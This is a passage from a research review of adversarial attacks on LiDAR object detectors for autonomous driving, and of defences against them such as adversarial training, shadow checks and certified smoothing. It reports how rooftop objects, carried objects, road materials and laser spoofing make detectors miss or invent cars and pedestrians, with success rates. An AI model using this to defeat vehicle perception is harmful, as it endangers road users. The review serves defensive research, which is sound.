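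It is also unclear how much of the drop in AP the attack caused. When the attack targeted the loss for the second stage's box corrections, AP for easy cars was between 26.0 and 26.3 whether it altered position, orientation or both. AP beyond 30 m hardly changed from its clean value. These attacks may have changed very little, in which case something else in the test pipeline lowered the AP from 47 to about 26. Similarly, a strong penalty on point movement cut the average change in the point cloud by 97%, but AP recovered only to 23.65.

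Li, Wen and colleagues also applied the perturbations computed on PointRCNN to PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars that uses information about which parts of space are visible. Its mAP fell from 35.4 to 20.6 with position errors and to 14.8 with the full trajectory. The results for PointPillar++ include no random trajectories, so they don't show how much of the drop in mAP depends on the computed pattern.

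The researchers propose spoofing satellite positioning to cause trajectory errors, but they did not test this on a vehicle. Position errors that differ from packet to packet are implausible, because a 20 cm jump between consecutive packets in a real 50 ms sweep would imply a speed of 400 m/s. The smooth attack is more plausible, but a 10 cm drift within one sweep still implies a speed error of 2 m/s, and vehicles usually combine satellite positions with other measurements of their motion.

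### Solid objects

A solid object satisfies the sensor's constraints, because every new point comes from a real surface and the object blocks rays from reaching anything behind it. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed rooftop objects that make detectors miss the car underneath. They optimised one shape over all the cars in a training set, so the same object could work on cars it had not been designed for. They simulated the laser returns and inserted them into KITTI scans, without building a physical object.

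Their main success rate of 80% was measured on PIXOR, a detector that turns the scan into a grid and predicts boxes as seen from above. One version of PIXOR records only whether each cell contains a point, and another records the density of points. The table gives the percentage of previously detected cars that each object hid. A car counted as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.7, measured from above.

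| Object designed on | PIXOR | PIXOR, density | PointPillars | PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3 | 66.0 | 8.2 | 20.1 |
| PIXOR, density | 66.4 | 80.9 | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| PointPillars | 54.9 | 38.4 | 57.5 | 28.4 |
| PointRCNN | 33.3 | 33.7 | 20.5 | 32.3 |

PointRCNN was the hardest detector to fool with an object designed for it. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because PointRCNN proposes a box from every foreground point, so the attack has to suppress hundreds of proposals for a nearby car. Their map of success by location supports this explanation, since the attack almost never hid cars close to the sensor but did much better on distant cars, which have fewer points.

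A more controlled test also supports processing the points before putting them on a grid. When Tu and colleagues replaced PIXOR's occupancy grid with a small PointNet in each vertical column and kept the rest of the network the same, the detector became much more robust. Processing points directly can therefore help against a large added object, even though it seems to be a weakness when an attacker shifts every point slightly.

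The 32.3% success rate against PointRCNN is a lower bound. Tu and colleagues used a genetic search for all four detectors because some of them block gradients, and a gradient attack on PointRCNN might have done better. LiDAttack, which searches for new points for each car, reported far higher success against the same detector.

Tu and colleagues also tried a much smaller change. They took ordinary objects that people might carry on a car roof and moved each part of the surface by at most 3 cm. Against PIXOR, a couch hid 23.3% of cars before optimisation and 68.6% afterwards. For a chair, the rate rose only from 14.1% to 23.3%. The optimisation could also rotate the object freely and slide it by up to 10 cm, so the 3 cm changes may account for only part of the increase. The object added to the roof was still large, and the car's own shape did not change.

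Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, looked for pedestrians that detectors miss. They first altered pedestrians in CARLA and measured how often six detectors, including the point-based PointRCNN and IA-SSD, still found them. The table gives detection rates in per cent, averaged here over three scenes.

| Detector | Ordinary pedestrian | Altered structure | Carrying objects |
|---|---|---|---|
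| PointRCNN | 90.7 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| IA-SSD | 83.8 | 21.8 | 31.0 |
| SAFDNet | 94.2 | 87.5 | 30.0 |
| VoxelNeXt | 84.6 | 84.5 | 21.5 |
| HEDNet | 86.9 | 84.1 | 22.2 |
| PDV | 80.4 | 80.1 | 14.1 |

Changing the pedestrian model's structure, which the paper calls its topology, seriously degraded only the two point-based detectors. The changes did not use any detector's gradient, so the difference can't come from a misleading gradient in the voxel-based networks. This is some of the best evidence that point-based detectors depend more on exact shape. But the paper doesn't give the size of the changes in centimetres, and the two point-based detectors also sample points in ways that the others do not.

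Every detector lost much of its accuracy when pedestrians carried objects, though the point-based ones lost slightly less than the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues then used PointRCNN to optimise the combination of person and objects. On average, the six detectors missed the resulting pedestrians 87.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for random combinations. Most of the effect therefore came from the bulky objects themselves, and the optimisation added about 17 percentage points.

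The same study also tested two attacks on PointRCNN in simulation that move points directly. These hid the pedestrian in 63% to 64% of cases, compared with 94.6% for the optimised objects. The paper doesn't give comparable perturbation budgets, so the result shows only that its large added objects worked better than its point movements.

### Tests with a real LiDAR

Li, Wang and colleagues then tested their carried objects with a 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary vehicle. The test involved five people and ten optimised poses. The researchers had fine-tuned the detectors on about 5,000 frames of real scans. They counted an attack as successful if the detector produced no box for the person or one with an IoU below 0.1.

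In the real-world test, PointRCNN failed in 84.6% of cases and IA-SSD in 90.3%. The other four detectors failed in 81.6% to 90.6% of cases, so there was no clear difference between point-based and voxel-based designs. The attack succeeded more often when the LiDAR had fewer beams. With 32 beams, its success rate rose to 94.3% against PointRCNN and 96.2% against IA-SSD.

These results show that a real sensor can record scans in which point-based detectors miss a person. The reported figures include no rate for people carrying randomly chosen objects, so we can't tell from them how much the optimisation contributed outdoors. Frames from the same walk resemble one another, so there are far fewer independent trials than frames.

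Removing points can make a detector report an object that isn't there, as well as miss a real one. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto et al., 2025) studied an attack called Shadow Hack, in which a flat material on the road returns almost no laser light. The resulting gap in the point cloud resembles the shadow behind a car, and some detectors report a car there. Of the 28,242 cars labelled in KITTI, 332 have no LiDAR points and about 10% have ten or fewer, so a network trained on these labels may learn that an empty patch can be a car.

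The researchers placed a real LiDAR at five distances from the material and recorded 50 frames at each. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector falsely reported a car.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND-IoU | 0 | 98 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The attack worked over a wider range of distances in simulation, where SECOND-IoU, a variant of SECOND, reported a false car in nearly every frame between 8 and 23 m. The 50 real frames at each distance came from an unchanging scene, so a result of 100% or 0% is closer to the outcome of one trial than of 50 independent trials.

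PointRCNN detected no false cars at any distance in the simulations, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not include it in the real test. This may be because PointRCNN proposes boxes only from foreground points, and a gap in the road contains none. The attack also failed against PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, driving datasets where annotators label only objects with LiDAR points. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule made the attack much less effective. The weakness therefore comes largely from the training labels.

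Tests of laser spoofing are closest to the original idea of moving points, because a false echo changes the measured distance along a ray. You et al. draw on PRA, HFR and A-HFR, three published spoofing attacks that remove points. In experiments with HFR, position errors were about 10 cm within a frame and 35 cm between frames. In the work on A-HFR, the share of points an attacker could reliably remove fell as the vehicle's speed rose. When You et al. applied the A-HFR removal rates for 50 km/h to KITTI pedestrians, the attack hid 67.38% of them with three slices, or 92.70% when they used the saliency map to choose the slices.

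In You and colleagues' simulations, removing whole slices succeeded more than 98% of the time with position errors of the size measured within a frame, and more than 94% of the time with errors of the size measured between frames. Small perturbations would probably tolerate position errors much less well, because a 10 cm error is as large as the biggest budget in the PGD tests. A sideways error of that size could give one point the displacement meant for its neighbour, which may need to move the opposite way. The smooth trajectory attack suggests that patterns shared by many points could survive better, but it was tested only in simulation.

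## Defences in experiment and in proof

A defence can alter the scan before the detector reads it, train the detector on attacked scans, or check the detector's boxes against the physics of LiDAR. The most ambitious defences come with a proof that no attack up to a given size can change the output. Most of the experimental evidence on defending point-based detectors comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested defences on the same eight detectors they had attacked.

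### Altering the scan

An attack fits its displacements to one exact scan, so a harmless change to the scan might make them ineffective. Zhang and colleagues attacked KITTI scans using PGD with a budget of 10 cm, then tried seven changes to the input. They mirrored the scan, rotated it by 22.5° or enlarged it by 2.5%, each time reversing the change in the predicted boxes. They also rounded all coordinates to the nearest centimetre, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, kept a random 95% of the points, or removed outliers from clusters of points.

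The table gives mAP ratios in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary attack, which ignores the defence, and the second is for an adaptive attack, which takes it into account.

| Change to the scan | PointRCNN | 3DSSD | PointPillars | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.44 | 19.07 | 7.28 | 47.29 |
| Mirror | 28.21 / 17.72 | 33.00 / 16.46 | 41.73 / 8.62 | 57.38 / 47.13 |
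| Rotate | 25.44 / 16.83 | 31.56 / 19.44 | 59.52 / 7.66 | 59.88 / 47.80 |
| Enlarge | 15.86 / 16.23 | 19.38 / 18.89 | 52.13 / 7.71 | 54.14 / 47.51 |
| Round | 16.46 / 17.04 | 17.00 / 19.65 | 11.53 / 7.75 | 48.03 / 47.59 |
| Add noise | 16.04 / 14.35 | 22.17 / 18.67 | 14.08 / 6.83 | 48.49 / 45.87 |
| Keep 95% of points | 25.84 / 14.85 | 24.84 / 19.40 | 9.46 / 7.51 | 51.69 / 47.48 |
| Remove outliers | 18.04 / 14.13 | 24.98 / 14.80 | 9.38 / 7.08 | 47.75 / 44.21 |

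Against the ordinary attack, rotation raised PointPillars' score from 7.28% to 59.52%, and mirroring raised PointRCNN's from 14.44% to 28.21%. Most of this benefit disappeared under the adaptive attack, where the same defences left PointPillars at 7.66% and PointRCNN at 17.72%.

The size of each change partly explains the results for the ordinary attack. Rounding moves a point by less than 1 cm, which is too little to undo displacements of up to 10 cm. Enlarging the scan by 2.5% moves a point at 20 m range by 50 cm, which puts it in a different pillar and usually changes its offset from the pillar's centre. This may be why enlarging helped PointPillars so much. But within a neighbourhood of 0.5 m radius, enlarging changes a point's position relative to the centre by at most 1.25 cm, and it hardly helped PointRCNN or 3DSSD.

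Testing a defence against an attack that ignores it amounts to a transfer test from the undefended detector to the defended one. PointRCNN kept only 25% of its mAP with scan rotation as the defence, but at least 56% against perturbations made on other KITTI-trained detectors. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems to protect PointRCNN better than rotating the scan.

### An attacker who knows the defence

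Zhang and colleagues justify the adaptive test with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For a fixed rotation, a short argument shows why the defence fails. If $f$ is the detector and $R$ the rotation, the defended detector computes

$$F(X) = R^{-1} f(RX)$$

Rotation preserves distances, so an altered scan $X'$ is within the budget of $X$ exactly when $RX'$ is within the same budget of $RX$. Attacking $F$ on the original scan is therefore the same problem as attacking $f$ on the rotated scan. Rotation can help only if the detector is more robust on rotated scans. The same argument applies to mirroring. Enlarging the scan gives the attacker a slightly larger budget, because a 10 cm displacement becomes 10.25 cm.

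Fresh random noise is harder to attack, because the attacker can't know it in advance. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over many possible noise patterns. At each step, the attacker draws $K$ patterns $n_1, \dots, n_K$, adds each one to the current scan and computes a separate gradient. In the notation of the PGD attack, the point then moves to

$$\hat p_i = p_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\nabla_i J(X^t + n_k)}{\|\nabla_i J(X^t + n_k)\|_2}$$

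and the attack clips the result to the budget as before. For example, suppose one noise pattern suggests a step of 0.8 forwards and 0.6 to the left, and another suggests 0.8 forwards and 0.6 to the right. The average is 0.8 forwards. The sideways parts depended on the noise and cancel out, while the forward part works against both patterns. With EOT, the attack on PointRCNN was as strong as if there had been no noise.

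Zhang and colleagues used EOT only against added noise. Keeping a random 95% of the points is also a random defence, so averaging over many random selections might strengthen the attack on it. Even without this averaging, the adaptive attack cut PointRCNN's ratio under this defence from 25.84% to 14.85%.

Removing outliers causes a different problem for the attacker because, as with farthest point sampling, backpropagation can't show how to change which points remain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds*, explain that such obfuscated gradients can make a defence look secure when only the attack's gradient has failed. Their example is DUP-Net, a classifier defence that removes statistical outliers. A later attack defeated it by replacing the removal step with a linear approximation when computing gradients.

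Li, Zhang and colleagues' own classifier projects the points onto a lattice and converts the result into a 2D image. Under the attack that defeated DUP-Net, it classified 89.51% of ModelNet40 objects correctly, about 70 percentage points more than PointNet protected by DUP-Net. But they attribute this partly to inaccurate gradients through the projection, a problem similar to the one PGD had with SECOND, so the high accuracy is weak evidence about the worst case.

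Zhang and colleagues also tested their defences against deleted and added points, using only the ordinary attack. The defences barely helped against deletion, because no change to the remaining points can restore the missing ones. They worked better against added points, and enlarging the scan raised PointRCNN's ratio from 72.86% to 92.54%. But an attacker who knew about the enlargement could allow for it when choosing where to add points.

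### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of its input. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the ideal version solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X, G)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} L_{det}(X + \delta, G; \theta) \right]$$

For each scan $X$ with true boxes $G$, the attacker looks for the displacements that raise the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the displaced points. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this kind, so training uses an approximate attack. To save time, Zhang and colleagues used single-step PGD with a budget of 5 cm. They then tested the detectors at 10 cm.

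Conventional adversarial training lowered the clean mAP of seven of the eight detectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which uses both clean and attacked scans and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. It first converts the clean loss $L_c$ and the attacked loss $L_a$ into two numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-L_c}}{e^{-L_c} + e^{-L_a}}, \qquad p_a = 1 - p_c$$

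Each number then determines a weight:

$$\tilde w = -(1 - p)^{\gamma} \log p + \zeta$$

BAFT divides the two weights by their sum and uses them to combine the losses. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.5$. If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, then $p_c = 0.73$ and $p_a = 0.27$, which gives weights of 0.52 and 1.20. The clean loss therefore gets 30% of the total weight and the attacked loss 70%. Without $\zeta$, the clean loss would get only 3%.

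The table gives mAP on KITTI, first on clean scans and then under the point perturbation attack.

| Detector | Normal training | Adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 72.62 / 10.49 | 70.94 / 38.36 | 72.27 / 35.24 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 / 13.63 | 69.90 / 34.67 | 71.33 / 31.81 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 / 4.90 | 64.69 / 47.16 | 65.16 / 44.94 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 / 35.37 | 73.31 / 60.53 | 75.23 / 67.48 |
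| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 / 59.67 | 73.19 / 69.71 | 76.61 / 78.42 |
| SECOND | 69.64 / 49.30 | 65.62 / 84.99 | 70.35 / 77.27 |
| PDV | 75.91 / 46.77 | 71.65 / 87.61 | 74.34 / 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 / 56.22 | 72.68 / 83.29 | 74.12 / 82.11 |

Adversarial training raised PointRCNN's mAP under attack from 10.49 to 38.36 but lowered its mAP on clean scans by 1.7 points. BAFT almost eliminated that drop and still reached 35.24 under attack. These gains are far larger than those from any transformation the attacker knows about. Even so, the attack removes about half of PointRCNN's clean mAP, and a stronger attack could remove more.

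Training on added points harmed the point-based detectors. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93, and its mAP under the same kind of attack fell from 56.80 to 30.35. 3DSSD's clean mAP fell from 71.48 to 36.00. The training itself probably failed for these two detectors, because a trade-off between accuracy and robustness should have raised mAP under attack. With BAFT, PointRCNN recovered to 63.14 on clean scans and 54.54 under attack, still below normal training on both measures. None of the other six detectors lost more than 1.7 points of clean mAP.

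Training on scans with deleted points was safer but less effective against the attack. With BAFT, PointRCNN's mAP rose from 49.74 to 53.80 under deletion and from 72.62 to 75.64 on clean scans. Training with BAFT on deletions also improved SECOND's mAP by 3.12% when half the scan lines were missing and by 0.88% in simulated snow.

A detector can become more robust to random noise without becoming robust to an attacker. *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes RSDNet, which uses several types of noise in training. As random point noise increased from the lowest level to a medium one, RSDNet's mAP on nuScenes fell from 68.7 to 34.2, while the baseline's fell from 67.8 to 23.0. This result does not show how RSDNet would perform under PGD. In 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues found that recent grid-based detectors were as vulnerable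 as older ones, and they recommended adversarial data augmentation for future models.

### Attacked scores above the clean score

After adversarial training, SECOND scored 84.99 mAP on attacked scans but 65.62 on clean ones. An attacker can always leave every point where it is, so SECOND's worst-case mAP can't be higher than 65.62. The attack made the scans easier for the retrained detector, so 84.99 doesn't measure its robustness.

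One possible reason is that the training scans reveal where the objects are, because the attack computes its displacements from the true boxes. For example, if one gradient step tended to raise the points on a car by 5 cm and left the road unchanged, a detector trained on such scans could learn to treat raised points as a sign of a car. It would then do better on attacked scans than on clean ones, which lack that sign. Image classification researchers call this label leaking. The pattern from a single step is probably also easier to learn than one from forty.

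For LiDAR detectors, label leaking is only an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not test for it. If they kept the usual step size of $\epsilon/30$ in training, each point moved only 1.7 mm in the direction of its gradient, on top of a much larger random displacement, which would leave much less information to leak.

The reversed steps that Zhang and colleagues used against voxel-based detectors could also explain the high scores. After retraining, the reversed direction may help the detector, just as the ordinary direction sometimes helped SECOND before retraining. Only voxel-based detectors scored higher on attacked scans, although the attacks on PointRCNN and 3DSSD also used the true boxes. This pattern fits the reversed steps better than leakage alone, but both could contribute.

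Two tests would help separate these explanations. Computing the attack from the detector's own predictions instead of the true boxes would remove the leaked information at test time. Applying perturbations made on PointRCNN would avoid choosing a direction for SECOND.

The same problem affects the evidence for BAFT's weighting. Zhang and colleagues compared BAFT with a plain sum of the clean and attacked losses on one detector, PDV. The plain sum scored 73.59 on clean scans and 72.48 under attack, while BAFT scored 74.34 and 76.61. BAFT's score under attack is again higher than its clean score, so the roughly 4-point gain under attack may not reflect greater robustness. The 0.75-point gain on clean scans does not have this problem, but it is small.

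### Checking for shadows

A solid object blocks laser pulses, so it should cast a "shadow" directly behind it with few or no LiDAR points. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) uses this shadow to detect false objects created by injected points. In 120 KITTI scans, they could identify a shadow for 597 of 607 objects.

Shadow-Catcher takes each box from the detector and works out where its shadow should be. For a sensor at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ whose far edge is at distance $d$, the shadow on the road has length

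$$\ell = d \, \frac{h}{H - h}$$

For example, a car 1.5 m high and 8 m away casts a shadow 24 m long if the sensor is 2 m above the road. Shadow-Catcher then searches the lowest 20 cm of this region for points. A real shadow may contain a few stray points near its edges, so the score gives more weight to points near the centre line and just behind the object. If the score is above a threshold, a second classifier distinguishes a false object from a real one whose shadow someone has put points into.

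Hau and colleagues tested their defence, Shadow-Catcher, against false cars, pedestrians and cyclists inserted 5 to 8 m ahead of the sensor, using at most 200 points each. It identified abnormal shadows with 94% accuracy but also flagged 6.9% of normal ones. They put its effective distance at 10 m, because further away 200 points may be enough to imitate both an object and its shadow.

The evaluation of Shadow-Catcher used the true boxes for real objects, and the method may do worse with predicted boxes. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined it with PointPillars. Car AP on clean scans fell from 72.34% to 50.58% at the recommended threshold, and fell less at higher thresholds.

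Shadow-Catcher only checks boxes that the detector has produced, so it can't find an object that the detector has missed. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) start from the shadows instead. They divide an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car into 30 cm cells, group the empty cells into shadows, and trace rays from the shadows back to the sensor. Points on those rays that don't belong to any detected box may belong to a hidden object.

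This method matched 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in the area. Its false-positive rate was 11.9%, mostly because it flagged real obstacles that had no labels, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The study simulated hiding attacks by deleting the objects' labels and did not run any attack on a detector. The method took 36.5 seconds per scan, far too slow for driving.

### Checking parts of an object

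Xiao and colleagues look for false cars by examining their parts. Their local objectness predictor divides the scene into columns 1 m wide, and a small PointNet or DGCNN classifies each column by whether it contains part of a real object. The inputs include each point's distance from the sensor, so the network can learn how dense a real object should be at that distance. An attacker limited to 200 points can't make a nearby false car as dense as a real one. The predictor deletes a detected box unless it classifies more than a set share of the box's columns (50% or 60%) as real.

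The predictor removed at least 70% of the false cars in most tests, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%. Under one white-box attack, it raised PointRCNN's car AP from 61.59% to between 70.82% and 72.84%. It also raised PointRCNN's car AP on clean scans by 1 to 2 points.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knew the predictor's weights and tried to fool the predictor and the detector at once. The best version of the predictor cut the attack's success rate from 44.78% to 12.53% for PointPillars and from 8.56% to 3.25% for PointRCNN. The PointRCNN result is weaker evidence, because the attack rarely succeeded even without the defence. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fooling both networks is hard because the two aims conflict, but a better-tuned attack might succeed more often.

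### Centimetre shifts and external checks

Shadow-Catcher and the local objectness predictor examine the boxes a detector outputs, so if moving points by a few centimetres makes PointRCNN miss a car, there is no box for them to examine. Xiao and colleagues leave object-hiding attacks to future work.

The reverse search for shadows could help here. Moving a car's points by up to 10 cm barely changes the empty area behind it, so the search might still find an obstacle there. An attacker limited to 10 cm also can't fill the shadow, since only points already within 10 cm of its edge can enter it. But the search can't distinguish a car from a traffic light, and nobody appears to have tested it against point perturbations.

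External checks are less useful when the detector finds a car but draws its box in the wrong place. A box 30 cm too far to one side still has a shadow behind it, and most of its columns still contain real parts of a car. The reverse search estimates an object's distance with an average error of 1.8 m, and its boxes have an average IoU of only 33.2% with the true ones. Those errors are much larger than the box error the check would need to detect.

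Shadow-Catcher could catch some of the false boxes that PGD creates. It could detect a false box on empty road, which would have ordinary road points behind it, but it could miss one around a bush or a wall, which would have a real shadow. The local objectness predictor could also be attacked, because it uses a PointNet or DGCNN with local coordinates. An attacker might move the points on a real car so that the predictor deletes a correct box. Xiao and colleagues tested their adaptive attack only on false cars.

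### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction, so it doesn't depend on how well someone searched for an attack. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) describes it as working with any base model. It runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the outputs, for example by taking the most common class. The noisy versions of two similar inputs largely overlap, so their combined outputs must also be similar. The proof doesn't require the network to be continuous, so the method suits networks that sample points or apply distance thresholds.

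Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis, and the base classifier assigns class A to noisy versions of the scan with probability $p$. An attacker moves the points by a total distance of at most $R$, measured as $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$. The probability of class A is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Class A remains the most common class as long as this value is above one half, which is true whenever $R < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established this result for classifiers in 2019.

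With $\sigma = 5$ cm and $p = 0.99$, the value assumed throughout the table, the certified distance is $5 \times 2.33 = 11.6$ cm. This is more than the largest PGD budget, but it applies to the combined movement of all the points. If $N$ points each move by $\epsilon$, the combined movement is $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$, so the guarantee for each point shrinks as more points move.

| Points moved | Certified movement per point with 5 cm noise | Noise needed to certify 10 cm per point |
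|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 cm | 4.3 cm |
| 200 | 0.8 cm | 61 cm |
| 1,024 | 0.4 cm | 1.4 m |
| 20,000 | 0.08 cm | 6.1 m |

Certifying a full LiDAR scan against the 10 cm attack would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6 m, and no detector could find a pedestrian in such a scan. The assumption that $p$ stays at 0.99 would fail at much lower noise levels. Smoothing can also favour some classes over others, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists shrinking decision boundaries as an open problem.

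Later certificates make more use of the structure of point clouds. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) introduces FreqCert, which uses frequency information to divide each ModelNet40 object into 32 overlapping groups of 128 points. It was more robust than randomised smoothing at every perturbation level tested. The smoothing baseline used $\sigma = 0.5$, which would be over 1 m on a car-sized object if the shapes were scaled to fit in a unit sphere, as is usual. Like randomised smoothing, FreqCert certifies classifiers of single objects against a limited total displacement of the points.

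### Limits on the number of altered points

PointGuard, another defence for classifiers, draws many random subsets of an object's points, classifies each subset, and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee depends on how many points the attacker alters, not on how far those points move.

Voting can protect the classifier when few subsets contain altered points. Suppose each subset contains 16 of 1,024 points and the attacker alters 10 points. About 85% of the subsets then contain no altered point, so their votes can't change. If class A originally had 80% of the votes and the next class had 10%, A still wins with at least 65% to the other class's 25% at most.

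This protection doesn't extend to PGD, which moves nearly every point. If all 1,024 points move, every subset contains only altered points and every vote can change. PointGuard is therefore a better defence against an attacker who can inject or alter a few points than against one who can shift the whole scan by a few centimetres.

### Certificates and symmetry

Some large changes to a scan should have a predictable effect on the output. If the whole scene turns by 30°, every box should turn by 30° as well. A model with this property is equivariant to rotation. Schuchardt and colleagues define a robust prediction for such tasks by the condition

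$$d_{out}\big(f(x),\; g^{-1} f(g x')\big) \le \delta$$

for every input $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and every allowed transformation $g$, such as a rotation. The definition transforms the altered input, runs the model, reverses the transformation in the output, and compares the result with the original prediction.

They prove that if a model has the same symmetries as its task, an ordinary certificate also covers inputs transformed by those symmetries. For example, a certificate for small point movements would also cover those movements followed by any rotation of the scene, but it would not cover larger movements of the points relative to one another.

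The theorem applies only to detectors that are exactly equivariant, and the transformation tests show that existing ones are not. If PointRCNN were equivariant to rotation, rotating the scan and then rotating the boxes back would not have changed its output. Instead, its mAP ratio under the ordinary attack rose from 14.44% to 25.44%.

### From one class to a set of boxes

Counting votes across noisy runs is easy for a classifier because it returns one class each time. A detector returns a list of boxes whose number, order and positions can change with the noise, so a certificate for a detector has to specify which boxes from different runs refer to the same object.

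The Gaussian bound can still apply to a single object. Suppose the detector produces a confident box that overlaps a given car with an IoU of at least 0.7 in 99% of noisy runs. With 5 cm noise, any attack with a total displacement below 11.6 cm leaves such a box in more than half of the runs. Before the planner can use this result, the boxes from different runs still need to be merged, and the merged box also needs a guarantee.

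Taking the median over noisy runs is one way to certify a box's coordinates. If half of the runs place the car's centre to the left of some line, then after an attack of total size $R = \sigma$ at most 84% do. The new median must therefore lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original runs. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a method called *Detection as Regression*, which uses median smoothing to certify object detection. It is unclear whether anyone has applied certified detection to PointRCNN, 3DSSD or Point-GNN.

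A useful certificate for driving would also have to rule out false boxes by proving that the detector reports no object in any empty part of the road. It would have to cover changes to the surroundings as well as to the object, since points several metres away can affect a Point-GNN box. A certificate that counted only the 200 points on a car would give a larger limit per point but would not cover an attacker who also moves points on the road.

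Computing time is another obstacle. To show with 99.9% confidence that an outcome has a probability of at least 99%, a tester needs 688 noisy runs that all give that outcome. Yang and colleagues measured 100 ms per scan for PointRCNN, so 688 runs would take over a minute for one scan.
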